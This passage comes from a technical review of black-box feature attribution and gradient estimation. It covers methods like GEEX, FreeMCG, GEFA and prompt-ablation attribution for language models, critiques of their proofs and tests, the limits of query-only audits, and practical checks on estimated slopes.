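2. Query the model at x(α) + σu.
3. Multiply the output by u/σ.
4. Repeat N times, average the products, and multiply component i by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

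As a formula, the attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/N · Σⱼ f(x(αⱼ) + σuⱼ)·uⱼᵢ/σ.

A single perturbation gives a very poor estimate of the gradient at its own position, but the attribution depends only on the average gradient along the path. Choosing positions at random also avoids the error of a coarse grid, such as the 0.90 above. Cai and Wunder prove that on a stretch of the path where f is linear, averaging m single-perturbation estimates is as precise as using m perturbations at one point of that stretch. They use mirrored pairs of perturbations to reduce the variance, and can generate the perturbations once and reuse them for every image.

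For large images, Cai and Wunder add mask smoothing, which blurs each perturbation so that neighbouring pixels change together. Each query is then more likely to disturb a whole local pattern, such as an edge. But the gradient formula assumes that pixels change independently, so without a correction for the correlations, the estimate converges to a blurred version of the gradient. Cai and Wunder acknowledge this trade-off and recommend smoothing only for inputs with many features.

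### What the attributions add up to

Cai and Wunder state that GEEX attributions converge to a set that adds up to f(x) − f(x′). However, random perturbations estimate the gradient of the smoothed function f_σ, so the attributions add up to f_σ(x) − f_σ(x′) instead. The two totals agree for linear and quadratic models, but not in general:

| Model | Baseline and input | σ | Change in f | Change in f_σ |
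| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | −3 and 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| x³ | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The proof relies on the incorrect claim that every term beyond the linear one in the Taylor series of f averages to zero. The squared terms do, because the normal distribution is symmetric, but the cubic terms do not. For f(x) = x³, the cubic term adds 3σ² to the estimated slope everywhere, which explains the excess of 3 in the table. A user can measure the total gap by querying the model at x and x′ and comparing the difference between its outputs with the sum of the attributions, though sampling error also contributes to the gap.

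The smoothing also helps with the threshold in the last row, where integrated gradients returns 0 and GEEX converges to 1.00. With mirrored pairs, about 1,400 queries are enough for a standard error of 10%, because the path crosses the threshold. A local estimate at x = 0.5 with the same σ would almost never reach it.

Cai and Wunder prove four further axioms, including Sensitivity, which requires a feature to have a nonzero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs. The proof of Sensitivity relies on completeness, so it has the same gap. Such axioms are a weak guarantee in any case. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any method satisfying a standard set of them can still produce attributions similar to gradient-times-input.

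### Deletion scores

To test GEEX, Cai and Wunder deleted pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and measured how fast the model lost confidence. If x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the image without its top i pixels, the score is the average of 1 − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)/f(x) over l deletions, and a higher score is better.

The experiments covered small convolutional networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), both made up of 28 × 28 greyscale images, and the Inception V3 network on 299 × 299 ImageNet photographs. Each black-box method could query the model 5,000 times per image. The baseline was black for the small images and a blurred copy for the photographs. "Deleting" a pixel meant replacing it with its baseline value or, in a second version of the test, with random noise. RISE, one of the competing methods, runs the model on randomly masked images and scores each pixel by the outputs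 when that pixel is visible.

| Method | Access | MNIST, baseline | Fashion-MNIST, baseline | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | full | 0.9434 | 0.9275 | 0.8805 | 0.9155 |
| SmoothGrad | full | 0.8838 | 0.8399 | 0.3781 | 0.8557 |
| GEEX | queries | 0.9466 | 0.9350 | 0.7952 | 0.9058 |
| RISE | queries | 0.9101 | 0.8931 | 0.7659 | 0.8699 |
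| LIME | queries | 0.8653 | 0.8167 | 0.6928 | 0.8837 |
| Raw estimated gradient | queries | 0.8833 | 0.8379 | 0.3806 | 0.7289 |
| Random order | none | 0.3085 | 0.3567 | 0.4003 | 0.7434 |

GEEX had the best score of the query-only methods in every test, and on the small images it narrowly beat integrated gradients. Cai and Wunder attribute this to its denser sampling of the path. On ImageNet it scored worse than integrated gradients, but the gap narrowed as they allowed more queries.

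A budget of 5,000 queries is very small for the ImageNet photographs, which have 268,203 features each. Central differences would take 536,406 queries at a single point. By the error formula for linear models, 2,500 mirrored pairs leave an error about ten times as long as the gradient. The estimates for individual pixels are therefore mostly noise, and the good ranking must come from pooling neighbouring pixels and from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is exact. The small images have only 784 features, so forward differences take 785 queries per point, and the same budget would cover all the pixels at six points on the path. Cai and Wunder didn't include this simpler method in the comparison.

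On ImageNet with baseline replacement, the raw estimated gradient scored below random order. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation, but there may be another cause, since the same problem can arise in a linear model, which never saturates. Replacing pixel value xᵢ with x′ᵢ lowers a linear model's output by gᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where gᵢ is the slope for that pixel. A high slope is therefore a reason to replace the pixel early only if the pixel is brighter than its replacement. With a black baseline it always is, and raw slopes did well on the small images. A blurred copy is often brighter than the original, so a ranking by signed slopes could easily be no better than chance. Ranking pixels by the slope at the input multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would have been a useful control. Without it, the tests can't separate the benefit of following the path from the benefit of that factor.

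The replacement also changes the scale of the scores. With noise, even random deletion scores 0.7434 on ImageNet, presumably because scattered noise ruins a photograph wherever it falls. All the tested models were differentiable networks, so the results show how well queries can substitute for backpropagation, but not how GEEX performs on trees.

### Good scores from inaccurate gradients

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, measured the accuracy of the estimated gradients directly. Their likelihood-ratio estimator is the same as the one-point estimator. They replaced the exact gradient with this estimate in four methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and used them to explain four ImageNet classifiers.

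The cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient from backpropagation was 7.8% with 1,000 noisy copies of the image, 11.4% with 10,000 and 20.5% with 100,000, where 100% means the vectors point in the same direction and 0% means they are perpendicular. For a linear model with 150,528 features, the two-point estimator would reach about 25% with 10,000 copies and 63% with 100,000. The measured similarities are probably lower because the method didn't subtract f(x) and because smoothing adds a bias that doesn't shrink with more copies.

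Adding noise only inside a random rectangular block raised the similarity to as much as 38.5%, with blocks a tenth of the image's size. Zhang and colleagues prove that blocks reduce the variance if every pixel receives noise as often as it would without them. But if each pixel is inside the block a tenth of the time, this takes ten times as many queries. With the number of queries fixed, two-point estimates for a linear model whose slopes are spread evenly over the image have about the same variance with and without blocks.

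Yet the maps made from these estimates did better in deletion and insertion tests than maps made from exact gradients. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's confidence as they deleted the pixels each map ranked highest (lower is better) and as they inserted those pixels into a blank image (higher is better). For integrated gradients on the ResNet-18 network, estimated gradients gave a deletion score of 10.3 and an insertion score of 64.8, compared with 11.9 and 62.2 for exact gradients. The estimated version scored better in all 32 comparisons across four methods, four networks and two scores, so a good deletion score is not evidence that a method has recovered the gradient. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise in the estimates acts as a smoother.

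Zhang and colleagues also applied the estimator to GPT-Vision, a closed model that answers questions about images in text. The estimator requires a numerical score, so they used a separate open model to measure how close each answer was to the correct one. When GPT-Vision gave a wrong answer about the speed of two cars, the map highlighted the left car but barely the right one. They conclude that GPT-Vision can't judge speed from the image, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single map that depends on how another model measures similarity.

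### Perturbations that look like photographs

Independent pixel noise produces images unlike anything in the training data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, address this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Their method, FreeMCG, works like this:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Remove it with one step of the diffusion model, which returns an estimate of the average clean image that could lie behind the noisy one.
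3. Query the classifier on the result.
4. Repeat, and compute the covariance between each pixel and the classifier's score for the predicted class.

For attribution, Kim and colleagues use 100 samples at each of seven noise levels, so one explanation takes about 700 queries.

C-LIME multiplies the same covariance by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the perturbations. FreeMCG deliberately omits this factor, so for small perturbations its result is approximately Σ∇f. Multiplying by Σ stretches the gradient along directions in which realistic images vary and shrinks it along others, which removes the speckle that people can't interpret.

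Σ∇f also assigns attribution to features that the model doesn't use. Suppose f depends only on x₁, and x₂ has the same variance as x₁ and a correlation of 0.9 with it. Then Σ∇f gives x₂ nine-tenths of the attribution of x₁, while C-LIME would give it zero. The same problem could affect one of the paper's findings. Kim and colleagues used FreeMCG to alter chest X-rays until a classifier no longer detected an enlarged heart. The ribs also became more distinct, and the researchers infer that the classifier has learned to associate visible ribs with healthy patients. But the diffusion model learned from the same collection of X-rays. If ribs tend to be clearer in images of normal hearts, FreeMCG could make them clearer even if the classifier ignores them.

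A natural-looking FreeMCG map isn't evidence that the map faithfully explains the classifier. Every FreeMCG map is a weighted sum of differences between realistic images, so it would tend to contain edges and shapes whatever the classifier computed.

The quantitative tests are more informative. Kim and colleagues removed pixels in order of attribution and filled the gaps by noisy interpolation from the surrounding pixels, so that the shape of the hole would reveal less. A ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell faster with FreeMCG's ranking than with the plain gradient, gradient-times-input or integrated gradients, all of which need full access to the model. FreeMCG's result was close to that of SHAP, which they treat as a reference because it is itself based on removing parts. FreeMCG was also the most stable, scoring 0.40 on a measure of how much the map changes when the image changes slightly,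 compared with 0.68 for RISE and 1.09 for the plain gradient.

### From pixel values to probabilities of presence

None of these estimators applies directly to text, because a word can't be changed by a small random amount. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) extends GEEX by estimating gradients in a "proxy space" instead of the input space. This lets the method work for any type of input, and its estimates of the Shapley values are unbiased. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features.

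A construction from game theory, the multilinear extension, explains how a path of gradients can lead to Shapley values. Let each feature be present with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and replace absent features with their baseline values. The expected output F(p₁, …, p_d) is a polynomial in the probabilities, so it has a gradient even if the model is a tree or the features are words. Its partial derivative is

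∂F/∂pᵢ = (expected output with feature i present) − (expected output with feature i absent).

Integrating this derivative as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value of feature i. Every feature is certainly absent at the start of the path and certainly present at the end, so the attributions add up to exactly f(x) − f(x′), without the gap that smoothing causes in GEEX.

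The path also divides credit differently. Suppose a model approves an applicant only if x₁ and x₂ are both above 0, the baseline is (−1, −1) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight path, x₂ crosses its threshold a quarter of the way along and x₁ halfway. The model approves the applicant when x₁ crosses, so GEEX with a small σ gives x₁ all the credit. With probabilities, F = p₁p₂. Both derivatives equal α when p₁ = p₂ = α, and integrating α from 0 to 1 gives each feature ½.

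Traditional sampling methods for Shapley values estimate a feature's marginal contribution by comparing outputs with and without it. Cai and colleagues argue that this can waste information. A random mask keeps some features and drops others, so one output can contribute to the estimates for all of them. They report that GEFA gave better explanations in quantitative tests across various settings.

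### Removing parts of a prompt

For language models, a common approach is to fit a linear model to the effects of removing text, much as LIME does. *ContextCite* (2024) uses it to find which parts of a document a model relied on for its answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Split the document into parts, such as sentences, and draw random masks that decide which parts to keep.
2. For each mask, compute the probability that the model would give its original answer.
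3. Convert that probability P to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)).
4. Fit a linear model to the changes in log-odds with the lasso. The coefficients are the attributions.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that log-odds are a more natural target for a linear model than probabilities, because a linear model can predict any number, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. For example, suppose each of two sentences multiplies the odds of an answer by 10. The answer's probability is 0.01 with neither sentence, 0.09 with one, and 0.50 with both. Adding a sentence raises the probability by 0.08 or 0.41, depending on whether the other is present, but always raises the log-odds by 2.3.

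The lasso suits this problem because an answer usually depends on only a few parts of the text, so the fit can succeed with fewer queries than there are parts. Removing parts one at a time takes one query per part. *ContextCite* tested this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of news articles and one of questions about documents. It counted a part as relevant to a sentence of the answer if removing that part changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two, and found that a small number of random removals was enough for a faithful fit. A smaller model can replace the target model to save computation, but *AttriBoT* found that smaller replacements gave less faithful attributions.

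A linear fit can't represent interactions, such as the effect of "not" on "good". *ProxySPEX* fits boosted trees to the masked outputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. Its predecessor, SPEX, could handle about 1,000 features but needed tens of thousands of model runs. When several words interact in a language model, smaller groups of those words usually interact too, and *ProxySPEX* uses this pattern to reduce the number of runs.

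All of this requires the probability of a given answer, as does the method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). That method uses only the model's next-token probabilities to score each prompt token by how much including it raises the probability of the response. Many commercial interfaces return only text, so the user has to turn each reply into a number some other way.

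Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SMA*, do this as one step of a privacy audit. They alter random words of a prompt, collect the replies, and score each one by its length relative to the prompt plus a measure of similarity. With the masks as rows of a matrix M and the scores in a vector r, ridge regression gives the attributions

β = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀr,

where λ > 0 keeps the solution stable. This works with closed models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but the attributions depend on the score. The printed formula measures similarity between the reply and the altered prompt, while the accompanying text describes similarity to the original reply. The original reply is the better reference, because an answer can change from yes to no and remain equally similar to the prompt.

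The regression also has no intercept. If the score were the same number c for every mask, no word would matter. But with 19 words, masks that keep each word half the time, and a small λ, the regression would still give every word an attribution of about c/10. Adding an intercept would fix this. Sun and colleagues evaluate the audit as a whole, so their results don't show how accurate the attributions are.

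Regression uses queries efficiently because every reply contributes to the estimate for every word, whereas *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* tests one token at a time. But regression still needs a new set of queries for each new prompt. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, move the querying to a training stage. They collect prompts and replies from the target model and train a surrogate to score how well a prompt sentence and a reply sentence fit together. The surrogate then guides the training of a small interpreter network, which estimates how much each prompt sentence influences a chosen reply sentence without querying the target model again.

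They report competitive attribution quality from text alone. But the interpreter is trained for one model, so a provider's update could make it outdated without the user noticing. A surrogate can also confuse association with influence. If two sentences often occur together in the training examples, it can score them as a good fit even when removing the prompt sentence would leave the reply unchanged. Testing for this requires new queries to the target model.

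## What an estimated slope leaves out, and how to check it

Even an exact slope can mislead readers. The simplest case is a model in which two features affect the output only in combination.

### Features that act together

A method that changes one feature at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and returns 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so both get an attribution of 0, even though changing both flips the output to 1. The same problem occurs with redundant features. If a lender rejects anyone with high debt or a missed payment, an applicant with both would still be rejected after fixing only one. Both features get an attribution of 0, although either was enough for the rejection.

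A joint step measures the interaction directly:

f(x + h₁e₁ + h₂e₂) − f(x + h₁e₁) − f(x + h₂e₂) + f(x).

This is 0 if the two effects add up, and 1 in the AND example. Because it combines four outputs, rounding the scores to two decimals can throw it off by up to 0.02. Dividing by h₁h₂ to get a second derivative makes the error much larger, up to 2 when both steps are 0.1. For trees, Scholbeck and colleagues see another advantage in joint steps, which are more likely to cross a split.

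Joint changes are hard to check because there are so many combinations of features. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so measuring every feature and every pair takes 211 queries. Measuring every combination takes 2²⁰ queries, or about a million. A 224 × 224 colour image has 11.3 billion pairs of features. In practice, a user has to choose a few joint changes worth testing.

Random perturbations can help with the choice, because they give a nonzero slope to features that matter only jointly. But the slopes don't show that the features interact. In the earlier example of an applicant at −0.5 on two features that must both exceed 0, each smoothed slope was 0.11. A linear model with those slopes would predict that raising both features by 1 adds 0.22 to the output, when it actually adds 1.

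### Inputs that never occur

When features are correlated, changing one alone can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 and both are measured in standard deviations, raising the first by 1 from the average while the second stays at its average gives a distance of 2.3. If the second rises by 0.9 at the same time, the distance is only 1. With a correlation of 0.99, the one-feature step gives a distance of 7.1.

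The training data do little to determine how a model should behave at points unlike the training records. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record. The models x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then make the same predictions on all the data, but their correct slopes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9), respectively.

Scholbeck and colleagues suggest keeping steps within the data by adjusting each step until its endpoint is no longer an extrapolation. In a joint step, the user can adjust each feature separately. This would also exclude the irregular effects at the edge of their random forest's training range. Another option is to move correlated features together. If x₂ rises by 1 whenever x₁ does, all three models give an effect of 1. But the same rule gives x₂ an effect of 1 in the model that uses only x₁, much as FreeMCG can assign attribution to pixels that a classifier does not use.

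The alternative is to accept the model's behaviour on strange inputs as a fact about the model. Someone who wants to know which features a model uses, or how it would handle a data-entry error, needs that information. The same choice arises in SHAP, where the "interventional" version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, while the "observational" version fills them in with values that fit the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real datasets to argue that the choice between them depends on the application.

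Correlation also makes rankings fragile. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. They checked the result with the Lean proof assistant. Among the three models above, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one and x₂ first for another, so retraining could reverse it. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, but the average describes the ensemble and doesn't settle which feature one deployed model relies on.

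### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Changing an input and rerunning the model is an experiment on the model. It isn't an experiment on the world that the model describes. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to severely ill patients:

| Patients | Share who get the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 10% | 2% | 5% |

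The drug lowers the risk of death in both severity groups. But if the groups are the same size, 27% of treated patients die, compared with 11% of untreated ones. An accurate model that omits severity therefore predicts that switching a patient from "no drug" to "drug" raises the risk by about 16 percentage points. This difference describes the model correctly but has the opposite sign from the drug's actual effect.

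Adding severity to the model corrects the differences in this example to −10 and −3 points. These differences equal the drug's causal effects only if nothing else influences both the treatment and the outcome. Querying the model can't test that assumption, so a causal claim needs a randomized experiment or outside knowledge of how the data arose.

A model can have a steep slope for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome, even when there are no hidden causes. Suppose one sensor reading, x₁, is a patient's signal plus electrical interference, and a second, x₂, is only the interference. The best estimate of the signal is x₁ − x₂, so the slope for x₂ is −1, although x₂ has no statistical association with the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods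 that give suppressors nonzero importance.

The slope of −1 correctly describes the model, because the model needs x₂ to subtract the interference. It would be wrong to conclude that the interference is a symptom of the patient's condition.

Models that perform equally well can disagree about which inputs matter. *Signal or noise?* compared electrocardiogram classifiers trained on the same data and task with different random seeds. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 for normal heart rhythm, where only a few segments of the recording should matter. A researcher who wants to learn about the heart should therefore compare several trained models, and treat a pattern that appears in only one as a property of that network.

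### The impossibility theorems

Methods that compare the input with a baseline were designed to avoid some weaknesses of the local slope, such as saturation, but they have a different weakness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, and linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each model.

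People may use an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". If they flipped a coin instead, their rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses would add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, a complete and linear attribution method can fail to exceed that total. The result applies to questions about local behaviour, the search for spurious features, and recourse (finding a change that would reverse a decision).

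Two models with one feature show why:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = −x + 6x² − 4x³

Models A and B are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and both average ½ between those points. At x = 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives each model an attribution of 1, and SHAP with background values spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives each an attribution of ½. But A has a slope of 1 at x = 1 and B has a slope of −1, so a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. Because the attributions are the same for both models, no rule based only on them can tell the models apart.

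Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a result that explains the example. If a method is complete for a baseline x′ and gives zero to unused features, then when a model uses only one feature, the method must attribute f(x) − f(x′) to that feature. This difference doesn't depend on how the model behaves between the two points or just beyond them.

The theorem shows that a large positive attribution is not, by itself, evidence about what would happen if the feature changed. It describes the worst case, though, so it doesn't show that SHAP values mislead people about most models.

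Difference quotients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, nor does it cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can be used to answer questions that are local enough. Here it distinguishes A from B. But it fails when the question extends beyond the region where the slope holds. For example, B has a slope of −1 at x = 0, but increasing x by 1 raises its output from 0 to 1.

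They advise defining the question first, then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. This can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. If an applicant asks whether another $5,000 of income would raise their score, two queries give the answer without a slope. A forward marginal effect is a direct evaluation of this kind.

Broader questions take far more queries. Testing every combination of ten features, each either left alone or changed by a set amount, takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries, and each extra feature doubles the number. Random sampling can take fewer queries but gives a weaker answer. If 300 random changes within some range all lead to rejection, then with 95% confidence, less than about 1% of the changes in that range would lead to approval. But an applicant needs only one change that works, and the sample could have missed it.

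### Audits limited to queries

External auditors of AI systems often have only query access, so they face the same limits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such audits can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't rule failures out. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system has no failures. There are also too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditors' choice of inputs biases the results.

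Casper and colleagues are particularly critical of explanations based on query access, which lets an auditor attribute a decision to input features only by altering the input and watching the output. They say these techniques are often misleading and can miss causal relationships between a system's inputs and outputs. This criticism is too broad, because two queries to a deterministic system establish how a single stated change affects its output. It is fair when an auditor uses a few such changes to explain the whole decision. Query access also hides a system's separate parts, so if a provider places a filter in front of a model, an estimated slope describes the filter and the model together.

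Casper and colleagues also point out that many query-based attacks estimate gradients inefficiently, when access to the model's internals would easily give more precise ones. Explanations can benefit from the same access, since a single backward pass can replace separate queries for each feature. They suggest interfaces that let auditors run computations on a model's internals without copying its parameters. A provider could return exact gradients this way, although designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem. Exact gradients wouldn't help with a tree or remove the limits that come from interactions or correlated features.

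*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about query access and argues that it should be the minimum for any audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system and work for any type of model. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong because a model may behave differently on probe inputs than on ordinary ones.

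### Four checks on an estimate

A user can test whether an estimated slope is accurate and whether it predicts the model's output for nearby inputs, but these tests can't show whether the slope corresponds to a cause in the world.

| Check | Faults it detects |
| --- | --- |
| Sweep the step size | A step that is too short or too long, and jumps in the output |
| Repeat with new random draws | Too few queries |
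| Test the estimator on a model with a known gradient | Mistakes in the formula or the code |
| Predict the change for new perturbations | Curvature, interactions, and a neighbourhood of the wrong width |

**Sweeping the step.** Trying a range of steps doesn't require estimates of noise and curvature, which formulas for the best step depend on and the user may have misjudged. With features measured in standard deviations, one could try nine steps from 0.0001 to 1, two per factor of ten. Central quotients at these steps take 18 queries per feature. For random perturbations or a local linear fit, the user varies σ instead.

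A smooth model with accurate outputs gives nearly the same slope over a wide range of step sizes h. If the estimates scatter increasingly as h shrinks, the cause is output noise. If they drift steadily as h grows, that suggests curvature. Once the step has crossed a single jump in the output, the quotient falls in proportion to 1/h, so multiplying it by h gives the height of the jump. For the applicant who earns 44.9 thousand dollars, the quotients were 100 at h = 0.1 and 10 at h = 1, and both give a jump of 10.

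The user should report the range of estimates as well as a preferred value. For this applicant, a fair summary is a slope of 2 points per thousand dollars for steps of $5,000 or more, and from 0 to 100 points per thousand dollars for shorter steps.

The simplest way to get an interval for an estimated slope is to run the whole estimate several times with new random draws. If ten independent runs give a mean slope of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the 95% interval for the mean is about 0.48 ± 0.04. Intervals for many features need some care, because with 20 independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its target is 64%.

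In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) get intervals from a single run. They treat each output as a linear function of the perturbed features plus a random error, with smaller errors for perturbations closer to the input. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each coefficient. They apply this to LIME and KernelSHAP and call the results BayesLIME and BayesSHAP.

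The 95% intervals were tested by computing them from 100 perturbations and checking how often they contained the coefficient estimated from 10,000, which should happen 95% of the time. Across two tabular datasets and several classes of images, BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 87.9% to 98.4%. The tabular models were random forests, which are piecewise constant, so the intervals worked reasonably well on that kind of model too.

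The same framework predicts how many perturbations an explanation needs. When each part of the input is present half the time, a 95% interval of ±W takes about

4s²/π̄ · (1.96/W)²

perturbations, where s² is the mean squared error of the linear fit and π̄ is the average weight of a perturbation. The 4 appears because a feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of ¼. With equal weights of 1 and a typical error of 0.2, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 250 perturbations and one of ±0.01 takes about 6,100. The number varied widely between inputs in Slack and colleagues' tests on one handwritten digit. At the stricter levels of certainty, some images needed 200 further perturbations and others 20,000.

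Querying the model mainly at perturbations where the current linear fit's predictions are most uncertain can reduce the number of queries needed. When Slack and colleagues did this on photographs of French bulldogs, explanations stabilized within a couple of hundred queries, while random sampling needed more than 1,000.

These intervals describe only the error from limited sampling. They are centred on an estimate of the best linear fit in the chosen neighbourhood, which may describe the model poorly. As the number of perturbations grows, their width shrinks to zero even if the fit is bad. Slack and colleagues therefore estimate the error of the fit separately, and that estimate doesn't shrink to zero unless the model is linear nearby. Coordinate differences on a deterministic model have no sampling error, so repeated runs agree exactly even when the step size is bad.

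**Testing on a known gradient.** The user can test the estimator on a model whose gradient is known. A logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) is useful for this because its gradient is p(1 − p)w. It should have as many features as the real model, and the user should round its outputs or add noise to match the real interface. The user then runs the estimator with its usual settings and compares the result with p(1 − p)w.

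Some mistakes show up on even simpler models. With μ = 0.1, MACEM's printed formula would return slopes ten times too large on a linear model. Testing SMA on a model that always returns the same number would have revealed the missing intercept in its regression. Zhang and colleagues did this kind of check when they compared their estimated gradients with backpropagation. The comparison showed that the estimates were inaccurate, even though the resulting maps had good deletion scores.

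To check that an estimator works on trees, the user needs a test model with a jump, because passing on a smooth model is no evidence that it does. For example, if the model's output steps from 0 to 1 at a threshold of 0, the slope at an input of 0.5 should be 0.35 under Gaussian smoothing with σ = 1.

The most direct check is to draw new perturbations δ, with sizes that matter for the question, and use the estimated slopes to predict how the output changes. Each predicted change is the sum of the slopes multiplied by the changes in their features. The R² of these predictions is 1 minus the mean squared prediction error divided by the variance of the actual changes. The perturbations must not have been used to estimate the slopes, because a linear model with 20 slopes and an intercept can fit 21 outputs perfectly even if they are pure noise.

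In the example of two features that must both exceed 0, even the best linear fit has an R² of only 0.27 at σ = 1. Part of the unexplained variance comes from the thresholds and part from the interaction. To separate them, the user can change each feature on its own, add up the resulting changes in output, and compare the sum with the effect of changing both features together. The sum and the joint effect are equal for any model without interactions, however curved it is. In this example, raising each feature by 1 separately gives changes that add up to 0, while raising both together changes the output by 1.

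The perturbations must also be large enough. If they all stay inside one leaf of a tree, every change in the output is 0, so an explanation that assigns 0 to every feature predicts the changes perfectly.

### Reading the tree instead

A user who has the splits and leaf values of a tree model can also use TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees. For T trees with L leaves and depth D, Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to TLD². The direct method in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) takes time proportional to TLM·2^M, where M is the number of features. For 20 features and 500 trees of depth 5 with 32 leaves each, TLD² is 400,000 and TLM·2^M is about 340 billion.

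TreeSHAP has two versions, which handle missing features differently. The path-dependent version follows both branches at a split on a missing feature and weights them by the share of training records that took each one. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that this implicitly assumes the splitting features are independent of the others. The interventional version fills in missing features from a background dataset. As Filom explains, its result depends only on that dataset and the model's input-output function, so it doesn't change if a different tree computes the same function. But it can create unrealistic inputs, because it mixes features from different records.

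Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, formally prove that the interventional algorithm works. They also adapt it to one-hot-encoded features and Shapley–Taylor indices, which assign values to interactions as well as single features.

TreeSHAP and finite differences measure different things, so their results can have opposite signs without either method being wrong. For the credit score that gains 10 points with every 5 thousand dollars of income, the average is 95 if incomes in the background data run evenly from 0 to 100 thousand. An applicant who earns 42 thousand has a score of 80, so the Shapley value of income is −15. A difference quotient with a step of 5 thousand is +2 points per thousand dollars. Income explains why this applicant scores 15 points below average, and more income would raise the score.

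One-feature differences and Shapley values can also disagree when features interact. In the AND model at (0, 0), both one-feature differences are 0. With (1, 1) as the background record, each feature's Shapley value is −½, because whichever feature changes to 0 first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the two features are equally likely to be first.

TreeSHAP is therefore a poor test of whether an estimated slope is accurate. A better test is to compare the estimate with the exact gradient of the smoothed function, which the user can compute from the boundaries and values of the leaves. The random-perturbation method estimates this same gradient, so if both calculations use the same σ, any difference beyond sampling error is a mistake.
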